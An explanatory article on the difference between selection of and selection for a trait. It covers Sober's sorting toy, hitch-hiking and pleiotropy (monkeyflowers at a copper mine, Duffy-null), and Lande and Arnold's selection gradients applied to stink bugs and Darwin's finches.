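# Selection of and selection for: traits that cause fitness and traits that ride along

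## What is the difference between selection of a trait and selection for it?

A trait is any feature in which the members of a population can differ, such as leg length or resistance to a disease. Natural selection can make a trait more common for two different reasons. The trait may help the organisms that have it to survive and reproduce. Or it may do nothing for them, and spread only because they also have another trait that helps. Philosophers of biology call both cases selection *of* the trait, but they call only the first case selection *for* it. Elliott Sober, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, drew the distinction under these names in his book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and explained it with a child's toy.

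The toy is a closed cylinder containing several discs stacked with gaps between them. Each disc has holes in it, and the holes get narrower from each disc to the one below. All the large balls are red, all the medium ones are yellow, and all the small ones are green. If someone shakes the toy with all the balls at the top, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones come to rest partway down, and the green ones reach the bottom.

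The small balls in the toy are also the green ones, so "the small ones" and "the green ones" both correctly identify the balls that reached the bottom. But only their size explains why they got there. If the toy had contained a small ball of another color, it would still have fallen to the bottom, and a larger green ball would have got stuck higher up. Philosophers call such statements about what would happen if things were otherwise counterfactuals. In another telling from 1984, which the blog Hodges' Model (2017) transcribes, Sober made the smallest balls black and the next size pink, but the argument is the same.

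Sober's definitions apply the same point to living things. Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010) quotes his 1984 wording, in which selection for a property means that "having that property causes success in survival and reproduction". Selection of a certain sort of object means only that the process left that sort better represented than before. So "selection for" is a claim about causes, while "selection of" is a claim about results and does not imply "selection for".

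Smallness gets a ball to the bottom of the toy only because the holes are the width they are, and a trait likewise helps an organism only in relation to its environment. Someone also has to decide that reaching the bottom counts as winning. If staying at the top counted instead, there would be selection for being large. Either way, as Sober pointed out in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the selection is for size and not for colour. In a living population, nobody has to decide what counts as success, because survival and reproduction are what count.

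### From balls to organisms

Unlike the balls in the toy, animals reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves, in which those with especially long legs run faster, catch more prey and so avoid starvation more often. If leg length is heritable, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents in it, long-legged wolves will become more common over the following generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals differ, their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

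Parents pass on genes, which lie along the chromosomes in their cells. Many genes exist in alternative versions, called alleles. Sober's *Philosophy of Biology* (2000) gives one standard definition of evolution as a change in the frequencies of genes in a population. Fitness is an organism's ability to survive and reproduce in its environment. A wolf that dies young in a rockfall may still have been fit, because fitness is an ability and not a count of offspring. Biologists are usually interested in the fitness of a trait rather than of one animal. A trait's fitness is the average fitness of all the organisms that have it.

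The toy leaves out reproduction, which led Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, to object that it pictures selection as a filter, when selection can occur without removing any individuals. He imagines ten healthy birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food. One pair metabolises food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every pair leaves offspring, and food stays plentiful for many generations, but the fast pair's genes make up a growing share of the population throughout that time. Luque is right that selection need not work as a filter, but his example still fits the definition of selection for a trait. The definition requires only that the trait cause greater reproductive success than the alternative does, and fast metabolism does so here.

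### The heart and its noise

The heart is the standard biological counterpart of the toy. Suppose some organisms in a population have hearts and others do not. Those with hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and those without do neither. The two traits are therefore coextensive, meaning the same individuals have both. Some generations later, every organism has a heart.

There was selection of pumping and selection of thumping. This follows at once from the short definition in Sober (2008), *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, on which there is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it. Pumpers and thumpers are the same individuals, so their averages cannot differ. (The definition of 1984 concerns the result of the process and this one concerns fitness. They part company when the fitter trait fails to spread, through bad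 luck for instance.)

To find out which of two traits there was selection for, one has to separate them, at least in thought. Sober suggests stopping a heart from pumping while letting it go on making its noise, then letting it pump while muffling the sound. The first animal dies, but there is no reason to think the second does any worse than before. So there was selection for pumping but not for making noise. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that such a claim about coextensive traits can ever be true, but the example shows what the claim means.

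A passenger is a trait, like the thump, that selection made more common without there being selection for it. Other writers call such a trait a hitchhiker or a free-rider.

Sober also uses "selection for" to define adaptation. A trait is an adaptation for doing something if the population has the trait now because it was selected for in the past, and it was selected for because it did that thing. The heart is an adaptation for pumping blood but not for making noise, even though it reliably does both.

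This definition depends only on a trait's history, so whether the trait is useful now is a separate question. Sea turtles dig nests in the sand with their forelegs, but, as Sober notes, following Lewontin, turtles had those legs before any of them came ashore to nest. The legs are therefore useful for digging without being an adaptation for it. An adaptation can also become harmful. If a predator arrives that hunts only flying prey, a bird's wings may do it more harm than good, but they are still adaptations for flying.

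### Passengers that do harm

The thump is neutral, or close to it. Other passengers lower the chances of the organisms that carry them, and Sober shows how with an invented herd of zebras. Each zebra is either fast or slow, and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease. Predators are common and the disease is rare, so speed matters more than resistance. The numbers stand for fitness:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
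|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

Resistance is an advantage in both rows, for fast zebras and for slow ones. Suppose first that the two traits vary independently, with a share *p* of the herd fast and a share *q* slow, so that *p* + *q* = 1. Resistant zebras then have an average fitness of 4*p* + 2*q*, and vulnerable zebras have an average of 3*p* + *q*. The difference is *p* + *q* = 1 in favour of resistance, so resistance spreads.

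Now suppose that every fast zebra is vulnerable and every slow one resistant, perhaps because one gene affects both traits or because two genes lie close together on a chromosome. Only two boxes of the table now contain zebras. Vulnerable animals have an average fitness of 3 and resistant animals 2, so vulnerability spreads through the herd although it helps no zebra. Vulnerable zebras do better only because they are fast. Here vulnerability lowers a zebra's fitness by 1 and speed raises it by 2. If vulnerability lowered fitness by more than speed raised it, the fast, vulnerable zebras would disappear instead.

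So there can be selection of a trait without selection for it, even when the trait is harmful. The reverse is also possible. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses a case from Sober's 1984 book in which a population has two types. Type A is more prone to disease, type B is more likely to be caught by predators, and the two dangers balance exactly. Neither type is fitter overall, so neither becomes more common. But resisting disease and escaping predators both cause animals to survive, so there is selection for each trait without selection of either.

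The exact balance is artificial, but Jeler finds something close to it in Candolin's 2004 laboratory study of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an aquatic insect. When males competed for mates, a large claw-like segment on the foreleg lowered a male's mating success and a large body raised it. Larger males also tended to have larger segments. The two effects offset each other, so Candolin found no net selection on segment size, even though it affected mating success. A trait may therefore be under selection even when it holds steady.

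### Passengers, side effects and chance

It is easy to run passengers together with two other things, the side effects of useful traits and the traits that spread by luck.

A side effect is something that a useful trait brings about besides the effect that makes it useful. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, give the example of the whiteness of bones, which comes from the calcium in them. Calcium presumably spread as a material for bones because it made them strong, and it also made them white. Buss and colleagues compare this to a reading lamp's bulb, which gives off heat along with light although nobody designed it to produce heat. They use one word, "by-product", for anything that occurs because it is coupled to an adaptation, and their examples are all side effects in this sense.

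Many side effects, such as the thump and the whiteness of bones, are also passengers. But "side effect" describes what produces a trait in an individual organism, while "passenger" describes how the trait became common in a population, so a trait can be one without being the other. The zebras' vulnerability may come from a gene near the one for speed rather than from speed itself, in which case it is a passenger but not a side effect. A moth's fatal flight into a candle is a side effect of its mechanism for flying toward light, but it may not be a passenger. Buss and colleagues mention it as a case of a mechanism that copes badly with a novel danger. If the mechanism became common before there were candles, no moth was flying into them at the time, so the fatal behaviour could not have spread along with it.

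Biologists use the word drift for changes in the frequency of a trait or an allele that happen by chance rather than by selection. Drift is strongest in small populations. Suppose the toy has only six green balls, three light and three dark, all the same size, and someone stops shaking it after a few seconds. Three dark balls and one light one might be at the bottom. Neither the shade nor anything that goes with it explains the surplus of dark balls, and the next shake could just as easily reverse it.

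Neither a passenger trait nor a drifting trait helps organisms reproduce, but both may become more common. A passenger spreads because the organisms that have it also have a trait that does help. The heart's thump spread because the organisms that had it also pumped blood, and if the same population started again from the same point, the thump would very probably spread again. A trait that spread by drift had no such link to a useful trait. Buss and colleagues draw a similar distinction between by-products and what they call noise, using a light bulb as an example. The bulb's heat is a by-product because it is connected with the way the bulb works, while the slight bumps in its glass are noise because they are not.

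### Why the difference matters for function

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, and the distinction between selection of and selection for is one way to make sense of this without assuming a designer. On the historical account, a part's function is the effect that explains why there was selection for that part. On the philosopher Robert Cummins's causal-role account, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever its history. Digging nests is therefore a function of the turtle's forelegs on Cummins's account but not on the historical one.

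## How can a trait spread without helping its bearers?

Vulnerability to disease spread through Sober's zebras because every fast zebra was also vulnerable. Traits can be tied together like this through linkage, where two genes lie so close on a chromosome that offspring nearly always inherit both, or through pleiotropy, where a single gene affects both traits.

### Linkage

Most animals and plants have their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. When an organism makes eggs, sperm or pollen, the two members of a pair line up and exchange stretches, a process called recombination, and each egg or sperm receives one of the resulting chromosomes. Recombination often separates genes at opposite ends of a chromosome, but close neighbours can stay together for hundreds of generations because an exchange seldom falls in the short gap between them.

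A new mutation arises on a single chromosome, which already has some allele at every other position. If the mutation helps its bearers reproduce, it becomes more common, and so does the stretch of chromosome around it, because offspring inherit the two together. Over generations, recombination shortens this stretch from both ends. An allele far from the mutation is soon separated from it and barely spreads as a result of the link, but an allele close by may spread nearly as far as the mutation does, even if it has no effect on the organism.

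Biologists call this process hitch-hiking, or a selective sweep. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces the word "hitch-hiking" to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer. Bacterial geneticists had already described the effect in 1951, reporting that neutral markers in their cultures suddenly changed in frequency when a favourable mutation spread.

### The 1974 model

How far a neighbouring allele rises in frequency depends on how long the sweep takes and how often recombination separates it from the favoured allele. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) quantified this in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. In their simplest case, each organism has only one copy of each chromosome. At one position, the chromosome has either the old allele *b* or the new allele *B*, and an organism with *B* leaves 1 + *s* offspring for every one that an organism with *b* leaves.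 At a neighbouring position, it has either *A* or *a*, neither of which affects fitness. The recombination fraction *c* is the chance per generation that recombination separates the two positions. *B* arises once, in a population of *N* organisms, on a chromosome that has *a*, so *a* is the passenger and no chromosome has both *A* and *B* at the start.

*A* can survive the sweep only by getting onto chromosomes with *B*. Let *p* be the frequency of *B*, *Q* the share of *B* chromosomes that have *A*, and *R* the share of *b* chromosomes that have *A*. *Q* starts at zero, and each generation adds to it

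*c*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *Q*).

For recombination to raise *Q*, a *B* chromosome has to recombine (*c*) with a *b* chromosome (1 − *p*). The exchange then raises *Q* only to the extent that *A* is more common among *b* chromosomes than among *B* chromosomes (*R* − *Q*).

A simple total follows if *R* − *Q* stays close to *A*'s starting frequency, as it does while few *B* chromosomes have picked up *A*. *B* multiplies by 1 + *s* in each generation, so it needs about (ln *N*)/*s* generations to grow from a single copy to a large part of the population (ln is the natural logarithm). For most of that time *B* is rare and 1 − *p* is close to 1. The fraction of its starting frequency that *A* keeps is therefore roughly

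(*c*/*s*) ln *N*.

With an advantage of *s* = 0.1 and a population of 1,000,000, the time is about 138 generations. At *c* = 0.001, by the formula, *A* ends at 13.8% of its starting frequency. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated 13.4% without the shortcut. The first three columns below are theirs. The last shows the final frequency of the passenger *a* if it starts at 0.5.

| Recombination fraction *c* | Fraction *A* keeps, by the formula | Fraction *A* keeps, computed in full | Final frequency of *a* |
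|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 0.0005 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.93 |
| 0.002 | 0.276 | 0.251 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.513 | 0.74 |

At *c* = 0.001, *A* falls from 0.5 to 0.067, so *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.933 without helping the organisms that have it. At *c* = 0.005, *A* falls only to 0.26 and *a* rises to 0.74. *a* gains even more when it starts out rare. If it starts at 0.05 and *c* is 0.001, it finishes at about 0.87.

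The formula works well as long as *A* keeps less than about a tenth of its frequency, but it gives far too high a figure when *A* keeps half. The error comes from treating *R* − *Q* as constant. Recombination also moves *a* onto *b* chromosomes, which multiplies the gap between *R* and *Q* by 1 − *c* in every generation. Over 138 generations this hardly matters at *c* = 0.001, but at *c* = 0.005 it halves the gap. At *c* = 0.01 the formula gives the impossible result that *A* keeps 138% of its original frequency.

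Because only the ratio of *c* to *s* enters the formula, a mutation with a tenth of the advantage raises the frequency of only those neighbours that are ten times closer. The distance also depends on dominance. For organisms with paired chromosomes, Maynard Smith and Haigh asked how close *A* must be for a sweep to cut it to a tenth of its frequency, again with a 10% advantage and *B* starting at one in a million. If a single copy of *B* helps, *c* can be as large as 0.00036. If *B* helps only organisms with two copies, *c* can be at most 0.00000001, because a recessive allele stays rare for a very long time, which gives recombination longer to act.

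Which allele becomes the passenger depends on chance. If *B* had arisen on a chromosome with *A*, *A* would have risen in frequency and *a* would have fallen. The chance that *B* arises on a chromosome with *a* equals the frequency of *a*, so the expected frequency of *a*, averaged over every chromosome on which *B* might have arisen, is the same after the sweep as before it. In that respect a linked passenger resembles a drifting allele, but only until *B* begins to spread.

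Maynard Smith and Haigh built the model to explain why surveys of enzymes had found surprisingly similar amounts of variation in different species. If drift alone removed neutral variation, a population of 100 million should keep it about 10,000 times as long as a population of 10,000. They estimated that with hitch-hiking included, the larger population would keep it only about four times as long. Charlesworth doubts that sweeps explain the enzyme data, and thinks it more likely that selection itself maintains many of the variants. Even so, later work on hitch-hiking builds on the model.

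### A lethal passenger at a copper mine

The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, grows on copper-rich soil at Copperopolis in California, where mining began in the 1860s. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* (Wright, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.77% of 2,796 plants from the mine tolerated copper, against 8.7% of 1,440 plants from 15 populations within 40 kilometres. When breeders cross plants from the mine with certain monkeyflowers from elsewhere, many of the seedlings turn yellow and die. In crosses between five Copperopolis plants and one line from Wales, an average of 83% of the offspring were dead or dying.

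For thirty years this looked like pleiotropy, in which one gene has two or more effects. In crosses between tolerant and non-tolerant plants, hybrid death always went with tolerance. Presgraves (2013) explains in *Hitchhiking to Speciation* that, because the species has 14 pairs of chromosomes, two unrelated genes seemed very unlikely to sit side by side by chance. A single gene was the simpler explanation.

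To test it, Wright and colleagues needed plants in which recombination had occurred very close to the tolerance gene. They raised 4,340 plants, tested each for copper tolerance and for a nearby genetic marker, and confirmed 36 in which recombination had separated the marker from the tolerance gene. They then crossed 18 of these with the Welsh line and counted sick seedlings in blocks of 60. Most of the non-tolerant plants had 5–15% sick offspring, and most of the tolerant ones had 45–62%. However, one tolerant plant had significantly fewer offspring die than the tolerant controls, and one non-tolerant plant had more die than nearly all the non-tolerant controls. A single gene with two effects could not produce these two plants, so tolerance and offspring death had to come from separate genes. On the team's map, the genes lie about 0.4 map units apart, so recombination separates them in roughly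 4 of every 1,000 offspring.

The mine's plants also show traces of a sweep. Wright and colleagues measured heterozygosity, the chance that two random chromosomes from a population differ at a given marker. At markers around the two genes, it was lower on the mine (0.45) than off it (0.73). At markers elsewhere in the genome, it was nearly the same on the mine (0.77) as off it (0.82). In their runs of Maynard Smith and Haigh's model, a strong sweep carried a passenger from 5% to high frequency if the passenger lay within half a map unit of the favoured gene.

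This is good but not quite conclusive evidence for hitch-hiking. The marker with the sharpest loss of variation lies next to the lethality gene, not the tolerance gene, and the team could not rule out that the lethality allele had some advantage of its own. They thought this unlikely because the allele has no other known effect and has not been found in any other population. The allele is also harmful only in crosses with plants that carry a partner allele, which the two neighbouring populations they sampled lack, so it may have done its bearers very little harm while it was spreading on the mine.

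### Pleiotropy

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, can spread a trait that doesn't help its bearers. A gene's product often works in several parts of the body, so a mutation that alters the product can change several traits at once. If one of those changes helps the organism reproduce, the new allele spreads, and the other changes become more common with it. There is selection for the allele, and the other changes are among its effects. In a selective sweep, a separate allele of a neighbouring gene spreads with the selected one, together with its own effects.

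A well-documented case is the Duffy-null variant in humans. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, enters red blood cells by attaching to a receptor on their surface. The variant changes one letter in the DNA that controls the receptor's gene, and people with two copies have no receptor on their red cells. According to *Blood group antigens and malaria susceptibility*, more than 95% of people in West and Central Africa lack the receptor, and vivax malaria is nearly absent there.

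The same variant lowers the number of neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, in the bloodstream. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* reports on 122 people without the receptor, nearly all of them African American. Their median neutrophil count was 1,450 per microlitre, just under the 1,500 that doctors use as the threshold for a deficiency. Their median count of all white cells was 3,240, compared with 6,650 in the laboratory's reference group. According to *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection*, the lower neutrophil count seems to do no harm because the body makes as many neutrophils as usual and they work normally, but more of them leave the blood for the tissues.

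It looks as though there was selection for protection against malaria, and the low neutrophil count rode along. Some details remain uncertain. Certain strains of *P. vivax* can infect people without the receptor, and *Invasion preferences suggest a possible role for Plasmodium falciparum parasites* raises the possibility that another malaria parasite helped the variant spread. Neither point suggests that the low count itself was beneficial. The harm it does today comes mostly from the medical response to it. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* cites a study of African American patients who had a bone-marrow biopsy solely because of a low neutrophil count, and 63% of them had the Duffy-null genotype.

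Other traits that spread through pleiotropy are deadly. The sickle-cell allele protects people who have one copy against severe malaria and gives people who have two copies sickle cell disease. The allele reaches a frequency of 18% in some parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where the disease became more common because the protection spread. The disease also limits the allele's spread, because more children inherit two copies as the allele becomes more common.

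### How the ties break

Recombination can separate a linked passenger from the favoured allele only during the sweep. Once every chromosome in the population has *B*, there is no *b* chromosome left for *A* to cross over from. After that, only drift, new mutations, migration or selection on *a* itself will change the frequency of *a*.

A harmful passenger can therefore become rarer again later, provided some copies of the better allele have survived. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated that, when selection would otherwise keep both *A* and *a* in the population, the sweep eliminates *A* with a probability of about *e*^(−*Nc*), so *A* is likely to disappear only if *c* is not much larger than 1/*N*. They checked this by simulating populations of 200. With *c* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, *B* spread through the whole population in 17 runs, and *A* disappeared in 7 of them. With *c* = 0.05, *B* did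 so in 13 runs, and *A* survived in all of them. In a population of a million, a sweep will rarely eliminate *A* unless the two genes are extremely close together on the chromosome.

About 9% of the monkeyflowers around the mine tolerate copper, which suggests that the tolerance allele may be older than the mine and may have spread from several plants at once. But Presgraves asks why, in that case, recombination had not already produced tolerant plants without the lethality allele. The tolerant plants off the mine might instead descend from plants on it, which would have left less time for recombination to separate the two alleles. Nobody has yet traced the history of the chromosomes well enough to tell which explanation is right.

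Recombination can't separate the effects of pleiotropy, because a single gene causes them. A person who inherits two Duffy-null copies gets both the protection and the low count. This will remain so unless a further mutation, either in the same gene or in another that modifies it, changes what the gene does. *Does resistance really carry a fitness cost?* describes such a modifier in the sheep blowfly, where one gene makes the fly resistant to the insecticide diazinon but reduces its fitness. A second gene, *Scalloped wings*, modifies that effect on fitness and also controls how much the left and right sides of the fly's body differ. Researchers have suggested that the resistance gene's product interferes with how cells stick together as the fly develops, and that the second gene alters this interference. According to the review, this was the only known modifier of its kind whose molecular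 basis had been worked out.

Pleiotropy also makes it harder to tell which trait was selected for and which rode along. Wright and colleagues could search thousands of plants for one in which tolerance and lethality had separated. Such a search would not help with the 370A allele of the human gene *EDAR*, because that single allele affects several traits. The allele is common in East Asia and shows strong signs of past selection. *Prioritising positively selected variants in whole-genome sequencing data using FineMAV* lists its reported effects, including thicker hair, shovel-shaped front teeth, more sweat glands and more branching of the milk ducts. Biologists have proposed several of these as the trait that was selected for, but have not agreed on one.

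### How common hitch-hiking is

Some of the best recent evidence comes from bacteria in the human gut. Strains of one species pick up stretches of DNA from each other, so a favourable mutation can spread from strain to strain along with the mutations near it, in what is called a gene-specific sweep. Mutations that change a protein are usually somewhat harmful, and selection usually keeps them rare. If several of them are common in one stretch of DNA, and the same bacteria tend to have them all, they probably spread with a favourable mutation nearby. Wolff and Garud (2025), in *Gene-specific selective sweeps are pervasive across human gut microbiomes*, used this pattern to detect more than 300 sweeps in about 30 species.

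Their simulations also showed that a harmful mutation can spread this way only if, as with the zebras, the benefit exceeds the harm. Harmful passengers may even be the norm. Weissman, Lohmueller and Garud (2026) point out in *The effects of hitchhiking and repulsion of deleterious alleles on linkage disequilibrium* that harmful mutations are so common that a new favourable mutation will probably arise on a chromosome that already carries several.

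Without recombination, *c* is zero for every pair of genes, so the whole genome spreads with any gene that is selected for. This also happens in tumours and in yeast cultures that reproduce without sex. Even in bacteria that exchange DNA, a whole genome can sweep if one clone outcompetes the rest of its kind quickly enough. *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome* reports such sweeps in at least 66 groups of gut bacteria.

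Most human variants seem to have had a selected neighbour, but to owe little of their present frequency to it. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) tracked allele frequencies over time in DNA from 15,836 ancient people. They identified 479 places in the genome where an allele had risen or fallen steadily enough over the last 10,000 years to be very probably under selection, and projected at least 3,800 in all. The overwhelming majority of human variants are statistically associated with at least one of these places, so nearly every variant has had some opportunity to hitch-hike. But steady selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies, and the rest came from migration, drift and other forms of selection.

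The count depends on the method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals. A signal also doesn't identify which trait was selected for. One allele in Akbari and colleagues' study rose from almost zero to a frequency of about 20% in 4,000 years, and people with two copies of it are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity. Nobody thinks selection favoured the disease itself, and Akbari and colleagues think infections drove the rise. But they warn that the marker they track at any such place may not be the favoured allele, which could even lie in a neighbouring gene. So the disease risk could have spread by pleiotropy or by linkage.

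Low variation near a gene is not conclusive evidence of a sweep, because background selection also reduces variation. When selection removes a harmful mutation, the neutral alleles on the same stretch of chromosome disappear with it. This requires no favourable mutation, unlike hitch-hiking, in which a favourable mutation carries neighbouring alleles to high frequency and displaces their rivals. Each removal has a small effect, but removals happen constantly because harmful mutations keep arising. Sweeps are rarer, but one can remove most of the variation in a region.

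Selective sweeps and background selection both reduce variation more where recombination is scarce. Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity in 178 species*, compared regions of high and low recombination across the primates and found on average 40% less variation where recombination was low. In their simulations, drift and mutation alone never produced such a pattern. Sweeps and background selection each did, but the results were too similar to distinguish between them. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that their simulations understate the importance of sweeps, because the simulations included so many favourable mutations that the sweeps interfered with one another.

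## How are the traits that matter told apart from their passengers?

When a drought kills most of the finches on an island, the survivors may have longer, deeper and wider beaks than the birds that died. This shows selection of all three traits, but there may have been selection for only one of them. To find which trait affected survival, biologists either compare individuals that happen to differ in one trait but not the others, or change one trait and leave the others alone.

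### Differentials and gradients

Finches with long beaks usually have deep beaks too, but some have beaks that are unusually deep for their length. If these birds survive better than birds with shallower beaks of the same length, depth itself probably affects survival. In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) turned this comparison into a calculation that works for many traits at once. According to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson 2023), field biologists had usually measured selection on one trait at a time before then.

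The calculation starts from the selection differential, *s*, the total change that selection makes in a trait's average within a generation. Stratton (2008), in *The Evolution of Phenotypes*, gives an example from Daphne Major in the Galápagos. The medium ground finches there had an average beak depth of 9.31 mm before the drought of 1977, and the survivors averaged 9.84 mm, so the differential was 0.53 mm.

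Holsinger (2001), in *Selection on multiple characters*, shows that a differential is always a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let *z* be an individual's value for the trait and *w* its relative fitness, meaning its fitness divided by the population's average. The average of *w* is then 1. After selection, an individual with twice the fitness counts twice, so the trait's new average is the average of *wz*. That gives

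*s* = mean(*wz*) − mean(*z*) = mean(*wz*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*z*),

and the last expression is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*. A positive differential therefore means only that the fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait, for whatever reason. It measures selection of the trait.

To get closer to selection for a trait, Lande and Arnold used the selection gradient, β, which is the effect of a trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held constant. In practice it is the trait's slope in a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the traits together. Differentials and gradients are related by

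*s* = **P**β,

where **P** is a table holding the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. With two traits, this is shorthand for two equations:

*s*₁ = *P*₁₁β₁ + *P*₁₂β₂

*s*₂ = *P*₁₂β₁ + *P*₂₂β₂

In the first equation, *P*₁₁β₁ is the change in trait 1 due to its own effect on fitness, and *P*₁₂β₂ is the change due to its covariance with trait 2.

Suppose both traits have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.8, and only trait 1 affects fitness, with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0. Then *s*₁ = 0.5 and *s*₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Trait 2 increases four-fifths as much as trait 1, even though it is only a passenger.

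Now suppose trait 2 does harm, with β₂ = −0.3. The differentials become

*s*₁ = 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.26

*s*₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10.

Trait 2 still increases, although selection acts directly against it. Vulnerability spread through Sober's zebras in the same way. Because the two traits are linked, the useful trait increases only about half as much as it did when trait 2 was harmless.

In the field, the calculation runs the other way. Researchers measure the differentials and the covariances, then solve for the gradients. For two traits with variances of 1 and a correlation of *r*, the solution for trait 2 is

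β₂ = (*s*₂ − *rs*₁)/(1 − *r*²).

With the figures above, this is (0.10 − 0.208)/0.36, which gives back −0.3. The method is less reliable when the traits are highly correlated, because the divisor is smaller. At a correlation of 0.8 the divisor is 0.36, but at 0.95 it is only about 0.1, so a small error in a differential produces a large error in the gradient. If two traits are perfectly correlated, like the heart's pumping and its thump, the divisor is zero and the equations have no single solution.

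### Bugs after a storm

Lande and Arnold tried the method on 94 stink bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Of these, 39 were alive and 55 were dead. Holsinger gives the results in standard deviations so the traits can be compared, and the figures after ± are standard errors. The scutellum is a plate on the insect's back.

| Trait | Differential | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
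| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The gradient for the thorax is strongly positive, so among bugs alike in the other three measurements, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. Yet the differential is close to zero, and the survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes, mainly because of the wings. Small wings were associated with survival, and bugs with small wings tend to have small thoraxes, with a correlation of 0.71. The wings therefore contributed 0.71 × (−0.74) = −0.53 to the change in the thorax, which nearly cancelled the thorax's own contribution of 0.58. The scutellum and the head contributed −0.10 and −0.02. The four contributions add up to −0.07, which matches the measured −0.06 apart from rounding.

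The scutellum shows the opposite pattern. It was clearly smaller in the survivors, but its selection gradient could easily be zero, so selection on the wing may have carried it along. With only 94 bugs, though, a moderate direct effect is also possible.

Differentials and gradients describe change within one generation. Inheritance determines how much of that change reaches the offspring, so predictions across generations use a table of genetic variances and covariances in place of **P**. Holsinger describes how Arnold applied this to garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and about 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. Arnold estimated the genetic covariances from about 1,000 offspring of 100 mothers, then calculated how much selection on each trait would produce those differences.

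On these figures, direct selection on the number of body vertebrae accounts for 91% of the difference in the body. Direct selection on the tail accounts for only 51% of the difference in the tail, and the other 49% was a by-product of selection on the body. A trait can therefore be partly a passenger. The percentages depend on the assumptions that the genetic covariances stayed constant and that selection rather than drift produced the whole difference.

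### The finches of Daphne Major

Daphne Major covers about a third of a square kilometre, which is small enough for researchers to follow individual finches through their lives. In 1977 only 24 mm of rain fell, and most of the medium ground finches, *Geospiza fortis*, died. The finches ate the small seeds first and were left with large, hard ones, which only birds with large beaks could crack.

Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, give the selection differentials for that drought and for another in 2004, again in standard deviations:

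| Trait | 1977, males | 1977, females | 2004, males | 2004, females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Beak length | 0.75 | 0.88 | −1.08 | −0.95 |
| Beak depth | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.94 | −0.91 |
| Beak width | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.87 | −0.81 |

All the traits in the table increased by a similar amount in 1977, but their selection gradients differed. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, selection that year mainly favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks. There was no evidence that it acted on beak length, which may have increased only because it was correlated with weight and beak depth.

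Price, Grant and Gibbs (1984), in *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, compared the 1977 drought with two later periods of high mortality, in 1980 and 1982. Direct selection commonly favoured greater weight and deeper beaks, but it favoured narrower beaks in all three periods, which surprised Price and his co-authors. The survivors of 1977 nevertheless had beaks about two-thirds of a standard deviation wider than the average before the drought, because beak width was correlated with depth and weight, as in the second worked example above.

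In the drought of 2004, by contrast, large-beaked *G. fortis* died in greater numbers than small-beaked ones. A larger species, *Geospiza magnirostris*, had begun breeding on the island in 1982, and by the start of 2004 about 150 of them were eating the same large seeds at a faster rate. About as much rain fell as in 1977 and the plants were the same, so Grant and Grant concluded that the competitor had made the difference. Large beaks helped only while there were enough large seeds to eat.

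Grant and Grant could not repeat the separation of depth from width because the two were too closely correlated (0.86 in the 47 males and 0.95 in the 24 females). When they left both traits out, beak length was the only trait with a significant gradient. But a combined measure of beak size also distinguished the survivors from the dead in both sexes, while a measure of beak shape did not. They therefore settled on overall size rather than length, and a sample of 71 birds is probably too small to support a finer distinction.

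### Traits that nobody measured

The method's main weakness is that it holds constant only the traits the researcher has measured. In the first worked example, a researcher who measured only trait 2 would get a gradient of 0.4, the same as its differential, and would mistake a pure passenger for a trait under strong selection. In the second, the researcher would get a gradient of 0.10 and would also be wrong about the direction of selection.

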